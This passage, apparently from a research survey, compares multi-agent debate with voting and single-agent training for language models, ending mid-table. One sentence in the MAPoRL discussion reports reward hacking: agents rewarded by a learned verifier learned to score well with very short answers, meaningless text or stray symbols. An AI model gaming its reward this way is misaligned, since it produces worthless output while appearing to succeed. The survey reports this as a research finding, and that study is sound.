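Sajjadi Mohammadabadi separates three ways to use computation: drawing more independent samples, letting one agent think for longer, and letting agents read one another's work. He proposes that to show communication helps, a team must beat a baseline that used at least as much of the matched resource. A baseline that does as well with no more of that resource is enough to rule out a gain. For example, a debate that beats a vote does not show that communication helps if the debate used more computation.

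He applied the rule to 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies, including those of Choi, Wunderlich, and Tran and Kiela. Teams beat a suitable baseline in 51 cases and failed to in 356. The other 109 were undecided. On average, teams scored 4.2 points lower than baselines that used repeated sampling or a matched budget. Only the study by Wunderlich and colleagues showed an average gain for teams, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes that it compared curves of accuracy against cost without matching the cost of each question. Other gains came when thinking budgets were very small, when teams had tools that the single agent lacked, or when several agents could search in parallel.

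These totals are not representative of research on teams, because six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical checks of earlier claims and one study supplied 180 of the configurations.

He also ran an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from the benchmark that Wunderlich and colleagues used. Five agents debating for three rounds scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent answers scored 58.1% and used 13,982. The difference could be due to chance, and the data are also consistent with debate being up to 3.5 points better. Mixture-of-agents did clearly worse than voting, scoring 7.2 points lower with the same number of tokens. Wunderlich and colleagues found the opposite with a much larger model. Both results may be right, since a small model may be worse at combining other copies' answers.

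The experiment provides little evidence about longer thinking, because the model has no thinking mode and did not write more when asked to reason at length. Most of that evidence comes from Tran and Kiela. All these experiments used models well behind the best of 2026.

### Why messages cannot add information

Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect single agents to do well. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that a team writes on the basis of C. A result called the data processing inequality then says that

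I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Rewriting or summarising a text cannot make it reveal more about the answer than the original did.

Suppose one worker reads a long file and sends a summary to a second worker, who answers from the summary alone. A single agent with the file could write the same summary and answer as the second worker would, so it would be right just as often. It could also check the file for anything the summary left out. The best possible single agent therefore does at least as well as the team. This resembles the earlier argument that one policy can write every message in a workflow.

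The argument fits a relay better than a debate. Debaters can still see the question, so reading each other's messages neither adds nor removes information. The inequality therefore doesn't imply that debate does worse than working alone.

It also assumes the best possible reader, and real models fall short of that. A worked solution to a mathematics problem contains only information that was already in the problem, but it can still help a model find the answer, because extra computation can bring out what was implicit in the question. Experiments are needed to show whether exchanging messages is a better use of that computation than drawing more samples or thinking for longer.

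Tran and Kiela discuss one such shortfall, in which a single agent has the whole context but cannot use it well. They tested this by corrupting the input to a Qwen model. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent beat the relay, but when they replaced 70%, the relay was clearly better. Masking tokens had a similar effect. When they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences, the single agent did as well as the relay or better. Adding irrelevant sentences comes closest to an ordinary cluttered context, so the exception may matter less in practice than the theory suggests.

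The argument also fails when no agent has all of C, as in a hidden-profile task, because repeated sampling cannot supply facts that an agent was never given. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with five agents and four options. A vote among 30 answers, each based on only one agent's facts, was right 1% of the time, because the facts the agents had in common pointed to the wrong option. Debate raised this to 18.2% using about the same number of tokens, while a single agent with all the facts scored 92.5%.

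The gain from debate did not come from pooling facts, however. As a control, the researcher replaced the agents' messages with messages about unrelated questions, and the agents scored 24.8%, higher than with their real messages and about the same as guessing. The agents stated all their private facts in only 6% of cases. Communication could have helped a lot, but this model did not use it well.

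### Debate as a process with no expected gain

Choi and colleagues offer a model of why discussion adds so little when everyone has the same information. In their model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After reading the group's answers, the agent adds 1 to each answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer.

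Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. It then reads five answers, its own and four from identical agents, and each answer adds 1 to the matching weight. On average, three are right and two are wrong, so its weights become 6 and 4, and it is still right 60% of the time. If four are right, its chance rises to 70%, and if only one is, its chance falls to 40%, but these changes cancel out on average. Mathematicians call a process like this, whose expected next value always equals its present value, a martingale.

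Voting does improve on the individual agents. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and answer independently, the majority is right about 68% of the time. Debate can weaken this effect by making the answers more alike. If the agents copy one another until they all agree, their vote is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single agent. So a vote after debate can be less accurate than a vote without it, even if debate leaves the average agent no worse.

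The result requires an agent's peers to believe in the right answer, on average, as strongly as the agent does. The model also assumes that agents count answers without judging the reasons behind them, though debate is supposed to make them judge those reasons. An agent that could recognise a sound argument would move towards the right answer more often than away from it. Support for the model therefore comes from the experiments, in which the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round.

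Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's version allows debate to help or harm. Let p be the share of agents that are right, a the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in one round, and b the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. Then

change in p = (1 − p)a − pb

Suppose discussion corrects 20% of wrong answers (a = 0.2) and spoils 10% of right ones (b = 0.1). A group that is right half the time then gains 5 points, but a group that is right 80% of the time loses 4. The break-even point is an accuracy of two-thirds. A strong group has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct, so its agents must be very good at telling right answers from wrong ones before discussion helps.

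Huang and colleagues found this weakness in single models too. When GPT-3.5 reviewed its own answers to the mathematics problems, it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and its score fell from 75.9% to 74.7% after two reviews. When the researchers stopped the process as soon as an answer was right, the score rose to 84.3%, but this requires already knowing the right answer.

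### Yielding to a wrong majority

Debate can also make a group look more certain than it should. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with shared information, all five agents ended the debate agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Debate did not reduce accuracy much, since a vote on the agents' first answers would have scored about the same. Its main harm was removing the disagreement that would have warned a user that the answer was doubtful.

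The hidden-profile experiment gives more direct evidence that agents yield to their peers. An agent that favoured the wrong option changed its mind in only 4.4% of cases when its four peers favoured that option too, compared with 63% when their messages were about unrelated questions. Reading four messages that supported its choice kept the agent from reconsidering.

However, models sometimes keep their positions in a debate. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions that have no correct answer. In more than 90% of comparisons, the models chose the same option at the end as at the start. How much agreement they expressed changed more easily. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the group, when told to be friendly, and in 10% to 19% when told to be hostile.

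Qian used newer models, and opinion questions may leave a model less room for doubt than hard factual questions do. For two of the models, Qian could see the probability of each option, and the option a model had already chosen stayed close to certain. Agents that agreed from the start also had no reason to switch, so the 90% figure does not measure resistance to pressure alone. But the study shows that agents can argue, or say they are convinced, without changing their positions, so a transcript of lively disagreement is poor evidence that they are learning from one another.

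### What fixed weights can reveal about training

These experiments all used models trained alone, so they cover only one row of the basic test described earlier and cannot show what a different kind of training would have produced.

If debate beat repeated sampling with the same compute, that would be evidence against the claim that joint training is necessary, because it would show that models trained alone can use one another's work. Wunderlich and colleagues' results are weak evidence that they can. Debate's failures fit the claim better, since agents that have never trained together might be expected to give way to peers who are wrong. But we would see the same failures if joint training didn't help.

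In one experiment, Choi and colleagues locked an agent's answer as soon as it was right, so that later messages could not change it. With five rounds of debate, the average score rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, above the 76.9% for voting. Agents that could tell good answers from bad ones might achieve some of that gain. When the researchers used the majority's answer as a substitute for the truth, debate improved but still scored lower than a plain vote.

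Joint training might teach agents to judge their peers' answers better. A model could also practise this alone, by grading stored right and wrong solutions. An experiment that trains agents in debate, as Park and colleagues did, therefore needs to compare them, in the same debate structure, with a model that has practised judging alone. It also needs to compare them with a vote among that model's independent answers, using as much computation as the debate.

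## Experiments that train language models to collaborate

Researchers have trained language models together in debates, in tasks where each agent has different facts, and in pairs that write text or code. Most of these studies compare a trained team with the same team before training, so they don't show whether training each model alone would have helped as much.

### Training for debate

In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) trained models for the kind of debate that Du and colleagues introduced. The agents all have the same job, so they don't need to assign or negotiate roles. They also all see the question and every answer, so they have little shared state to track. The debate mainly requires them to adjust to their peers, in the narrow sense of deciding whose answer to believe.

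The main experiments used Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, and two sets of questions. GSM8K contains the school mathematics problems used in Huang and colleagues' debate experiment, and ANLI asks whether one statement follows from another. The researchers trained two agents over three turns and tested teams of three. They began training with the second turn because they wanted to teach collaboration rather than mathematics.

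A separate network, the verifier, estimates the probability that an answer is right. An agent's reward combines the verifier's score for its own answer with the average score of all the agents' later answers. If every turn counts equally, then

reward = (own score + average score of all agents in each later turn) ÷ number of turns counted

Suppose an agent in the second of three turns gives a wrong answer that scores 0.3 but contains a useful step, and both agents then score 0.9 in the last turn. The agent's reward for that answer is (0.3 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.6. If the answer had scored 0.5 and both agents had then scored 0.5 in the last turn, the reward would have been 0.5. The paper also describes a simpler reward that counts only an agent's own later answers, and its list of training settings refers to the simpler one. The main results may therefore not depend on rewarding agents for helping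 others.

Park and colleagues could also add bonuses for persuading and being persuaded. An agent earns one bonus for correcting its answer when most of the others are right, and another for correcting it when most are wrong. It loses the same amount for abandoning a right answer in either situation. Two more bonuses depend on whether the majority moves to the right answer after the agent gives its own. One applies when the agent's answer was right, and the other when it was wrong but may have contained something useful.

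The bonus for siding with a correct majority had the clearest effect. Agents gave up a right answer that the majority shared in 2.7% of cases, down from 5.3%. The bonus did not make agents easier to persuade, since they switched from a wrong answer to the majority's right one in 21.9% of cases, down slightly from 22.9%. The bonus for resisting a wrong majority made no visible difference, and the bonuses for influencing others shifted the balance of good and bad changes by less than 0.3 percentage points.

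### Better teams of equally good members

To check whether the models had simply become better at the questions, Park and colleagues tested them without any discussion. Accuracy hardly moved:

| Model working alone | GSM8K | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.9% | 45.1% |
| Trained for the second turn | 60.4% | 45.8% |
| Trained for the third turn | 61.1% | 45.3% |

The trained teams nevertheless became more accurate from turn to turn. This also happened when the researchers trained a team on one set of questions and tested it on the other:

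| Team | Tested on | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | GSM8K | 67.7% | 68.8% | 64.0% |
| Trained on ANLI | GSM8K | 67.7% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| Untrained | ANLI | 48.2% | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Trained on GSM8K | ANLI | 48.2% | 49.9% | 50.7% |

Together, these results are good evidence that the training improved how the models used the discussion. But the last column makes the gain look larger than it is, because nearly half of the 8-point difference on GSM8K comes from the untrained team getting worse in the third turn. Compared with a vote on the first answers, the trained team gained 4.3 points on GSM8K and 2.5 on ANLI. Park and colleagues found that letting the untrained agents write answers twice as long did not help, but they did not compare the trained team with a vote among more independent answers, which had beaten debate in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

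The agents may also have learned to trust the verifier's scores, which is simpler than judging an argument. From the second turn on, their prompt includes the verifier's score for every answer and describes the scores as "generally quite reliable". The verifier classifies about 91% of mathematics answers correctly, so trusting it could help a team on both sets of questions. A baseline that picked the first answer with the highest score would have shown how much of the gain came from trusting the scores.

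One of the paper's examples fits either explanation. A serum makes a person grow an arm every three days and a leg every five, and the question is how many new limbs appear in fifteen days. Three agents answered 2, 12 and 4, and none of these answers scored above 0.17. After reading them, all three trained agents gave the right answer, 8. Two of the wrong answers included the correct counts of five arms and three legs, so the agents may have spotted the useful part. The low scores may equally have prompted them to start again.

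When a learned verifier supplied the reward, agents learned to score well with very short answers, meaningless text or stray symbols after the final answer, and the researchers had to add penalties and checks to stop this.

### The missing model and the missing strangers

Park and colleagues concluded that training models individually is not enough for collaboration, but they never tested a model trained alone by reinforcement learning in the debate. They used only untrained models and models trained to imitate debates as comparisons. Their conclusion therefore rests on their small mathematical game, in which the learner did not benefit from collaborating when its partner ignored it.

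The paper notes that with only one agent, its method would train a model to correct its own answers, which suggests a suitable control. A researcher could train such a model on the same problems, with the verifier's scores in its prompt, and then run the debate using only copies of it. If the copies did as well as the jointly trained agents, practice at revising answers would explain the gain. Two later papers by other researchers, *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) and *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), include models trained by single-agent reinforcement learning for comparison, and both report an advantage for training on debate.

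Testing agents only with their training partners also doesn't show how well they would work with unfamiliar ones. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) examined this with debates on GSM8K. Some agents trained with an ordinary cooperative partner, and others with an adversary that was learning to mislead them. Agents trained with the adversary were slightly less accurate in debate at the end of training but did better with unfamiliar partners at every model size. The researchers ran the training only once per model, but the result still suggests that the choice of training partners affects how well debaters adjust to others, as it did for game-playing agents.

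Hidden-role games exercise the same skill more directly, because the game assigns roles in secret and players have to work out who is on their side. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), models trained on such games were particularly good at inferring other players' roles from the discussion and predicting their decisions. They played against untuned models, so the comparison again shows what training added but not which kind of training was needed.

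### Learning by imitation

Teaching collaboration by training models to imitate good discussions would take fewer resources, but it lowered accuracy in an experiment by Park and colleagues. They generated 12,800 debates on GSM8K with untrained models, discarded those that ended in a wrong majority answer, and kept the 1,280 whose final answers the verifier rated highest. Models trained to reproduce these debates were 11.1 percentage points less accurate than untrained models in the second turn, at 57.8%, and 11.4 points less accurate in the third, at 52.5%.

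Imitation may have failed because of the examples rather than the method. Reinforcement learning used ten times as many problems. A model may also learn little from a debate that ends well, since agents that were right from the start only have to repeat their answers. By keeping only successes, the researchers removed most examples of how a discussion goes wrong, whereas reinforcement learning penalises an agent for bad revisions. Park and colleagues accept that more data might have helped, and mention two other groups that improved teams through repeated rounds of imitation with specially constructed examples.

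Both methods used multi-agent debates and differed in how the model learned from them, so even if imitation clearly failed, that would not show that a model has to train with live partners.

### Measuring what a message is worth

Agents in a debate all see the same question, so their messages mostly repeat or reinterpret information they already share. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that hold different facts. Its method, CoSIR, uses a table that rates four options on five attributes. Each rating is −1, 0 or +1, and the option with the highest total is the right choice. Two to four agents each see part of the table and discuss it over several rounds. In some tasks, the ratings that all the agents can see favour a wrong option, as in a hidden-profile task.

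The task exercises shared state tracking, because agents have to tell others what they lack and use what they hear. No agent has a special role, and the program fixes the speaking order, so the agents have nothing to negotiate.

The table makes it possible to calculate how much a message helps. A program works out the probability that each option is best, given only what an agent knows. It considers every possible way of filling in the ratings that the agent has not seen. Chen and colleagues then define

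team surprisal = − sum over agents of log₂(probability of the right option, given what that agent knows)

Suppose Option A is the right choice and only Agent 1 knows its safety rating, +1. When Agent 1 reports the rating, Agents 2 and 3 each raise the probability they give Option A from 1/4 to 1/2. Each one's surprisal falls from 2 bits (−log₂ 1/4) to 1 bit (−log₂ 1/2), so team surprisal falls by 2 bits. If both had already known the rating, team surprisal would not have fallen.

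The reward for the message is 1.39. The program multiplies the 2 bits by 0.7, because listeners randomly miss 30% of ordinary messages, and deducts 0.01 to discourage needless repetition. A statement must be true and the speaker must have a basis for it, so a lucky guess earns nothing. If a true rating temporarily makes the right option look worse, the speaker loses only the 0.01. The program also rewards an agent for asking a teammate for a rating, based on how much a truthful reply would help. Each agent then writes a private answer, and the program rewards the agent for choosing an option that fits its information and for adding up the ratings correctly.

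Chen and colleagues trained three models by self-play. At each turn the model wrote 16 possible messages, the program scored them all, and one chosen at random continued the discussion. When asking a question was the best move, the researchers added a few example questions so the model did not have to discover them on its own.

They then tested the models on seven tasks that they had not trained on. These included HiddenBench, calculations on data divided among agents, questions whose answers combine two documents, and logic puzzles. For comparison, the researchers also trained models by self-play with a reward only for the team's final result. These are the average scores over the seven tasks:

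| Model | Before training | Rewarded for the team's result | Rewarded for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

With the information rewards, every model improved on every task, though some gains were tiny. Qwen3-8B's score on HiddenBench rose from 64.2% to 75.0%. This transfer is impressive because the training used only small tables of ratings.

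The middle column counts against the idea that interaction alone teaches collaboration. Models that practised together and shared credit for the result gained between 0.2 and 1.6 points, while rewards for particular messages added about 3 more. The comparison is somewhat unfair to outcome-only training, because each discussion has only one result, while the program scored 16 messages at every turn. Training also lasted only three rounds of 60 games each, and more games might have narrowed the difference.

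It is also unclear whether CoSIR needs live partners. The program scores each message using only the discussion up to that point, so even a question is scored without waiting for the reply. A researcher could therefore take unfinished discussions from a frozen model and train another model to write the next message, which would be single-agent training on unusual prompts. Self-play supplies new discussions as the model improves, but Chen and colleagues did not test how much that matters.

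### What changed in the discussions

After training, agents in HiddenBench disclosed more of the private facts they held. The share disclosed rose from 68.5% to 74.3% for Qwen3-8B, from 24.5% to 33.9% for Qwen3-4B and from 9.9% to 15.3% for Gemma. Qwen3-8B also disclosed more in its first message, when teammates still had time to use the information.

For example, this helped in a task where four agents held four words each and had to count how often "delta" appeared in all 16. The untrained team exchanged totals without showing the words and agreed on 18, more than the number of words. In the trained team, one agent reported that it had no deltas but also listed its words, two of which were "delta". A teammate noticed the mistake and corrected the total to 5.

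To look for failures, Chen and colleagues had another language model read conversations from three of the tasks. These are the shares of conversations in which it found some of them:

| Failure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring another agent's input | 26.3% | 22.8% |
| Going ahead without a needed clarification | 36.4% | 32.0% |
| Checking the answer incompletely or not at all | 51.3% | 45.9% |
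| Withholding information | 18.5% | 18.7% |
| Repeating steps | 85.1% | 85.6% |
| Failing to recognise when to stop | 18.5% | 22.4% |

Agents used one another's information somewhat better, but their discussions were no better organised. The disclosure measure counts individual facts, while the withholding measure is a judgement about a whole conversation, in which a single missing fact may be enough to count as withholding. This difference may explain why the withholding figure seems to conflict with the rise in disclosure.

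Scores for mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions stayed within 0.8 points of their starting values. To keep them stable, the researchers also trained each model on answers that its original version had given to general questions. The stable mathematics scores make it less likely that the team gains came from better arithmetic, although the reward for adding up ratings trained that skill directly.

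### Rewarding only the decision

Outcome-only rewards achieved more in *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as MAPoRL. *TeamGym* built team decision tasks from real contracts, company filings and other documents, and divided the essential facts among the agents. In one experiment, copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered financial questions. Each speaker either chose who should speak next or ended the discussion and made the decision. The agents therefore had to track who knew what, and choosing the next speaker was a simple form of role negotiation. The only reward was a language model's score for the decision.

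The researchers trained on teams of various sizes, but for one set of questions they excluded all teams of four from training. The average score of these teams rose from 25.5% to 40.8%, though results varied considerably across three training runs. The share of discussions in which every agent spoke rose from 62.5% to 82.5%, although training did not directly reward participation.

To find the source of the gain, the researchers took discussions from the trained and untrained teams and had both versions of the model write a final decision for each. On a set of validation questions, decisions based on the trained team's discussions scored about 7 points higher on average than those based on the untrained team's. It made no clear difference which version wrote the decision, so the improvement came from the discussions. This is stronger evidence about collaboration than a team score alone.

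The teams of four only partly showed the same result. More agents spoke, but the researchers could not detect an increase in the share of essential facts that came up in the discussion. The trained teams also reached a decision more often, which may account for part of their higher score.

In a second experiment, the researchers assigned the roles. A coordinator questioned participants who had each read part of a contract, then wrote the decision. When the coordinator and participants trained together, their score on 36 validation tasks rose from 12.0% to 22.4%. The researchers also trained the participants with a frozen coordinator, then the coordinator with frozen participants, and the score rose from 12.1% to 23.3%. Training them in turn worked about as well as training them together, which counts against Yuan and colleagues' view that all the agents must learn at once. The evidence is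 limited because the researchers ran the alternating method only once and used the same 36 tasks to select the best version of each model.

The coordinator trained alongside its participants asked short questions, averaging 12.5 words, and always questioned everyone. The one trained with frozen participants averaged 48 words and questioned everyone in only two-thirds of the tasks. Neither way of questioning helped much with an unfamiliar kind of contract. The jointly trained coordinator still questioned everyone, but the score rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%.

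### Dividing the work

In their experiments with pairs, Liu and colleagues assigned the roles but left the agents to work out how their parts should fit together, without exchanging messages. In one task, the pair wrote a short and a long summary, and training raised their joint score from 23.2% to 94.5% of the maximum. That score came from simple formulas for length, shared vocabulary and linking words. Each agent could satisfy the formulas by settling on a fixed length and style, so the agents may have learned a convention suited to one scoring rule.

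The coding task is more informative because it includes tests of whether the program works. One model with 3 billion parameters wrote a helper function and another wrote the main function. On problems chosen because they divide naturally, untrained pairs passed 40.1% of the tests and trained pairs passed 71.2%. A single model with 7 billion parameters passed 63.4%, or 66.7% after reinforcement learning. But that model never worked as part of a pair, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of joint training.

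The trained coders found several ways to divide a problem. Sometimes the helper solved most of it and the main function added a backup in case the helper was wrong. Other times, the main function broke the problem into parts and left some to the helper. The reward included a bonus for using the helper but did not specify how. Each agent had to guess what code its partner would write, which is a limited form of tracking shared state.

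Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, let the agents work out their own roles. In one of their games, seven agents earn points by eating apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a river. Each agent chose from a list of actions and had its own small set of trainable weights. The team collected no apples before training and averaged about 93 per game afterwards, with some agents cleaning and others eating.

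When the seven agents shared one set of trainable weights, they collected almost nothing. In theory, one policy could specify what each agent should do, but this training did not produce such a policy. The researchers trained the shared version only once.

A rising score did not always mean that agents had divided the work. In a version of Overcooked where each cook could reach everything needed for soup, training raised the average from 0.2 soups to 6.8, but one cook did all the work. Agents cooperated when the kitchen's layout required it, with the ingredients on one side and the pots on the other. Mao and Perrault therefore recommend measuring behaviour as well as reward. Even where agents did divide the work, training had already largely fixed each agent's role in its own weights. A team of seven agents that had all learned to eat would still need the river cleaned, and the experiments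 did not test whether any of them would switch to cleaning it.

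## Direct comparisons with single-agent training

For a fair test of joint training, the single agent has to train on the same problems and then work in the same team. Zeng and colleagues ran this comparison on three kinds of team and found that single-agent training was usually at least as good. A second group trained one model among frozen partners and found that training in the team was usually better.

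### Three workflows trained both ways

Zeng and colleagues used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters in three workflows:

- **Answer-and-check:** a generator answers, and an evaluator either accepts the answer or sends it back with a critique. On mathematics, the generator gets up to three turns.
- **Voting:** three generators answer separately, and an aggregator chooses among their answers or combines them.
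- **Orchestrator:** an orchestrator proposes a plan, three workers write solutions, and a synthesiser writes the final answer.

They trained each workflow at each size on mathematics and on code, once with a shared policy and once with separate policies, which makes 36 runs. Every role earned a reward of 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. They also trained a model of each size alone, with the same algorithm and the same budget of training steps, and then placed it in every role. These are the percentages of 1,412 mathematics problems solved:

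| Workflow and size | Untrained model in every role | Model trained alone in every role | Trained together, separate policies | Trained together, shared policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-and-check, 0.6B | 11.3 | 32.8 | 39.5 | 29.5 |
| Answer-and-check, 1.7B | 28.7 | 48.4 | 57.6 | 50.5 |
| Answer-and-check, 4B | 48.2 | 71.9 | 75.2 | 65.8 |
| Voting, 0.6B | 11.7 | 32.1 | 28.5 | 28.3 |
| Voting, 1.7B | 31.2 | 50.2 | 50.9 | 46.5 |
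| Voting, 4B | 53.0 | 71.0 | 68.1 | 59.4 |
| Orchestrator, 0.6B | 13.0 | 37.7 | 36.0 | 31.6 |
| Orchestrator, 1.7B | 32.1 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 52.3 |
| Orchestrator, 4B | 54.8 | 76.1 | 67.9 | 69.6 |

Joint training made every team much better than the untrained model, but single-agent training usually produced an equal or larger gain. At the largest size, joint training added 15 points to the voting workflow, and single-agent training added 18. Only the answer-and-check workflow with separate policies clearly beat the model trained alone. On code, it was 4.0 and 3.1 points ahead at the two smaller sizes but 9.0 points behind at the largest. The run at the largest size ended early, which may explain part of the deficit, since the shared-policy version trained for longer and came within 1.2 points of the model trained alone.

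The voting teams did even worse when compared with a plain vote among three answers from the model trained alone, with no aggregator. That vote scored 36.9%, 57.8% and 74.0% at the three sizes, which was 6 to 8 points better than the jointly trained voting teams with separate policies and 9 to 15 points better than those with a shared policy. It was also better than using the model trained alone in every role, so that model must have been a poor aggregator. Joint training improved the aggregator, but mostly by teaching it to follow the majority. At 1.7 billion parameters, it sided with a two-to-one majority in 89% of cases, up from 73% before training. When one voter was right and the other two shared a wrong answer, it chose the right answer in only 4 of 21 cases.

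After training, the individual voters were also about 10 points less accurate at mathematics on average than the model trained alone, and the workers about 12, when graded on their own answers. This was despite the voters writing 24 answers to each training problem, compared with 8 for the model trained alone. The shared reward contributed to the gap, because about a quarter of the voters' rewarded answers were wrong. In an extra run at 1.7 billion parameters, the researchers rewarded each voter for its own answer, and the team's best score rose from 50.9% to 56.0%, still slightly below the plain vote.

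### Leaving hard answers unfinished

The only team that performed better did so through the retry strategy described earlier, in which the evaluator sends back answers that hit the length limit and the generator completes them. On mathematics, where the limit was 5,120 tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter generator hit it in 3% of its first attempts before training and 58% after training with the evaluator. It had learned to finish an answer mainly when the answer was likely to be right, and 89% of the first attempts it finished were correct.

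The team went on to solve 293 of the 808 problems on which the first attempt had hit the length limit, but none of the 67 on which the generator had finished with a wrong answer. It had not learned to correct mistakes, and the extra turns mostly let it reason for longer.

To measure what each part of the strategy was worth, Zeng and colleagues replaced the evaluator with a fixed rule, which sent back every answer that hit the limit along with a standard message. They gave the model trained alone the same retries, and separately let it write one longer answer:

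| Method | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team trained together, separate policies | 39.5% | 57.6% | 75.2% |
| Team's generator with the fixed rule | 34.3% | 60.4% | 74.9% |
| Model trained alone with the fixed rule | 33.3% | 55.9% | 73.3% |
| Model trained alone, one answer of up to 5,120 tokens | 31.4% | 49.9% | 66.6% |
| Model trained alone, one answer of up to 10,240 tokens | 33.8% | 57.4% | 74.6% |
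| Model trained alone, one answer of up to 15,360 tokens | 34.6% | 56.4% | 76.3% |

At the two larger sizes, the fixed rule worked about as well as the trained evaluator. At the smallest size, the evaluator added about 5 points, but largely by solving problems itself. In 344 of the 408 problems that the small team recovered, the evaluator stated the right answer before the generator did.

The generator learned something useful at the middle size. Under the same retry rule, it scored 4.5 points higher than the model trained alone, although it also wrote about 6,700 tokens per problem, compared with 4,100. At the other two sizes, its lead was small enough to be due to chance.

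When the model trained alone gave a single longer answer, it came close to the team's score at 1.7 billion parameters and matched it at 4 billion, using about half as many tokens. Only the smallest team kept a lead of about 5 points, and it used 14,100 tokens per problem, compared with 3,900 for the model trained alone.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that a model trained alone does not acquire the joint strategy. This is true in their experiment, but the model always had just one turn, so it could not benefit from leaving an answer unfinished. Training a single model with the same retries would better test whether the strategy needs a partner.

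These results come from one run per setting, and the researchers picked each run's best checkpoint using the same problems they used to report its score. After they corrected for this, the answer-and-check team led the strongest single-agent alternative by 3.2 points at the smallest model size and 2.1 at the middle size, but trailed by 1.1 at the largest. The models were all small and from one family. Every role saw the same problem, so the experiment could not show whether joint training teaches agents to share private information.

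### Why shared weights learned more slowly

In 16 of the 18 pairs of runs, separate policies reached a higher best score than a single policy playing every role, though some of the differences were tiny. In theory, a single policy can play every role if all the roles see the same information.

Much of the problem came from how training weighted the roles. The algorithm averages over the tokens in each message and then over messages, so a short message counts as much as a long one. In the 1.7-billion-parameter voting workflow, the aggregator wrote about 160 tokens per message and each voter about 2,200, so each aggregator token had about 14 times the weight of a voter's token. The aggregator made a quarter of the model calls but accounted for 76% to 90% of the gradient, which determines how training changes the model's parameters. Most of the learning therefore went into the aggregator's role,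 which needed little more than counting, and the voters improved slowly.

When the researchers gave longer messages more weight, the shared policy reached 90% of its gain after 136 steps instead of 281, compared with 109 steps for separate policies. But the reweighted policy lost 14.5 points after its peak.

The three voters shared one set of weights, which received three updates per training step. At 1.7 billion parameters, the team's score rose to 50.9% and then fell by about 10 points. Separate policies had declined in a similar way. When the researchers combined the three updates into one, the team's score kept rising and reached 60.9% after 470 steps. That is higher than the plain vote's 57.8%, but the model behind the plain vote had trained for only 290 steps. Making three separate updates may therefore partly explain the voting team's poor result, and a longer comparison with matched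 training could come out differently.

Zeng and colleagues also note that the better arrangement in Zhao and colleagues' experiments varied with the task and the size of the model. In Mao and Perrault's river game, seven agents with shared weights failed to divide the work, but this too may reflect the training method more than any limit on what one policy can do.

### Larger reported advantages

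Zhao and colleagues report a much larger advantage for joint training. On planning tasks with many steps, their jointly trained teams reached 96.0% to 99.5% accuracy, while single-agent reinforcement learning reached 14.0% to 47.0%. Long plans may give agents more chances to help one another than a single mathematics problem does. Some of the gap may also come from extra feedback, because Zhao and colleagues rewarded each role for its own work and compared several possible messages at every turn.

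Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MARTI*, compared jointly trained debaters with a vote among answers from a model trained alone. Their debates had two agents and two rounds, so both methods used four answers. These are average scores on three mathematics tests:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, vote among four answers | 20.4% | 34.9% |
| Untrained debate | 19.5% | 30.8% |
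| Model trained alone, one answer | 28.7% | 37.6% |
| Model trained alone, vote among four answers | 30.0% | 40.5% |
| Debate trained together | 32.1% | 45.6% |

Before training, voting did better than debate, as in most of the experiments with fixed weights. After joint training, debate did better. This is evidence for the advantage version of the claim, and the 5-point lead with Qwen is substantial. However, the comparison equalizes only the number of answers and doesn't account for the text that debaters have to read, and one of the three tests has only 30 questions. The comparison also doesn't show how well the model trained alone would have debated.

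The reward may matter as much as the partners. Zhang and colleagues rewarded each agent for improving on its own earlier answers:

reward = R + α(R − Q)

R is 1 if the agent's current answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, Q is the average of R over its earlier answers, and α sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 0.5, an agent gets a reward of 1.5 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right answer, and −0.5 for abandoning a right answer. Without this adjustment, the debating Qwen team scored 36.6%, which is lower than the model trained alone scored with a single answer. Chen and colleagues likewise found that training agents together helped little until they rewarded particular messages.

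*MAS-OPD* (2026) includes two single agents trained with GRPO, one that answers once and another that reconsiders its own output over several turns. Comparing a team with the second agent helps separate the effect of roles from the effect of several turns. Park and colleagues' debate experiment lacked this kind of control.

### What a model adds to a team

A model that does well alone may add little to a team whose other members already know what it knows. Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, measure a model's contribution by removing it:

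contribution = team's score − team's score without the model

In this invented example, a team of four models solves 80 of 100 problems:

| Model | Solved alone | Solved by the team without it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
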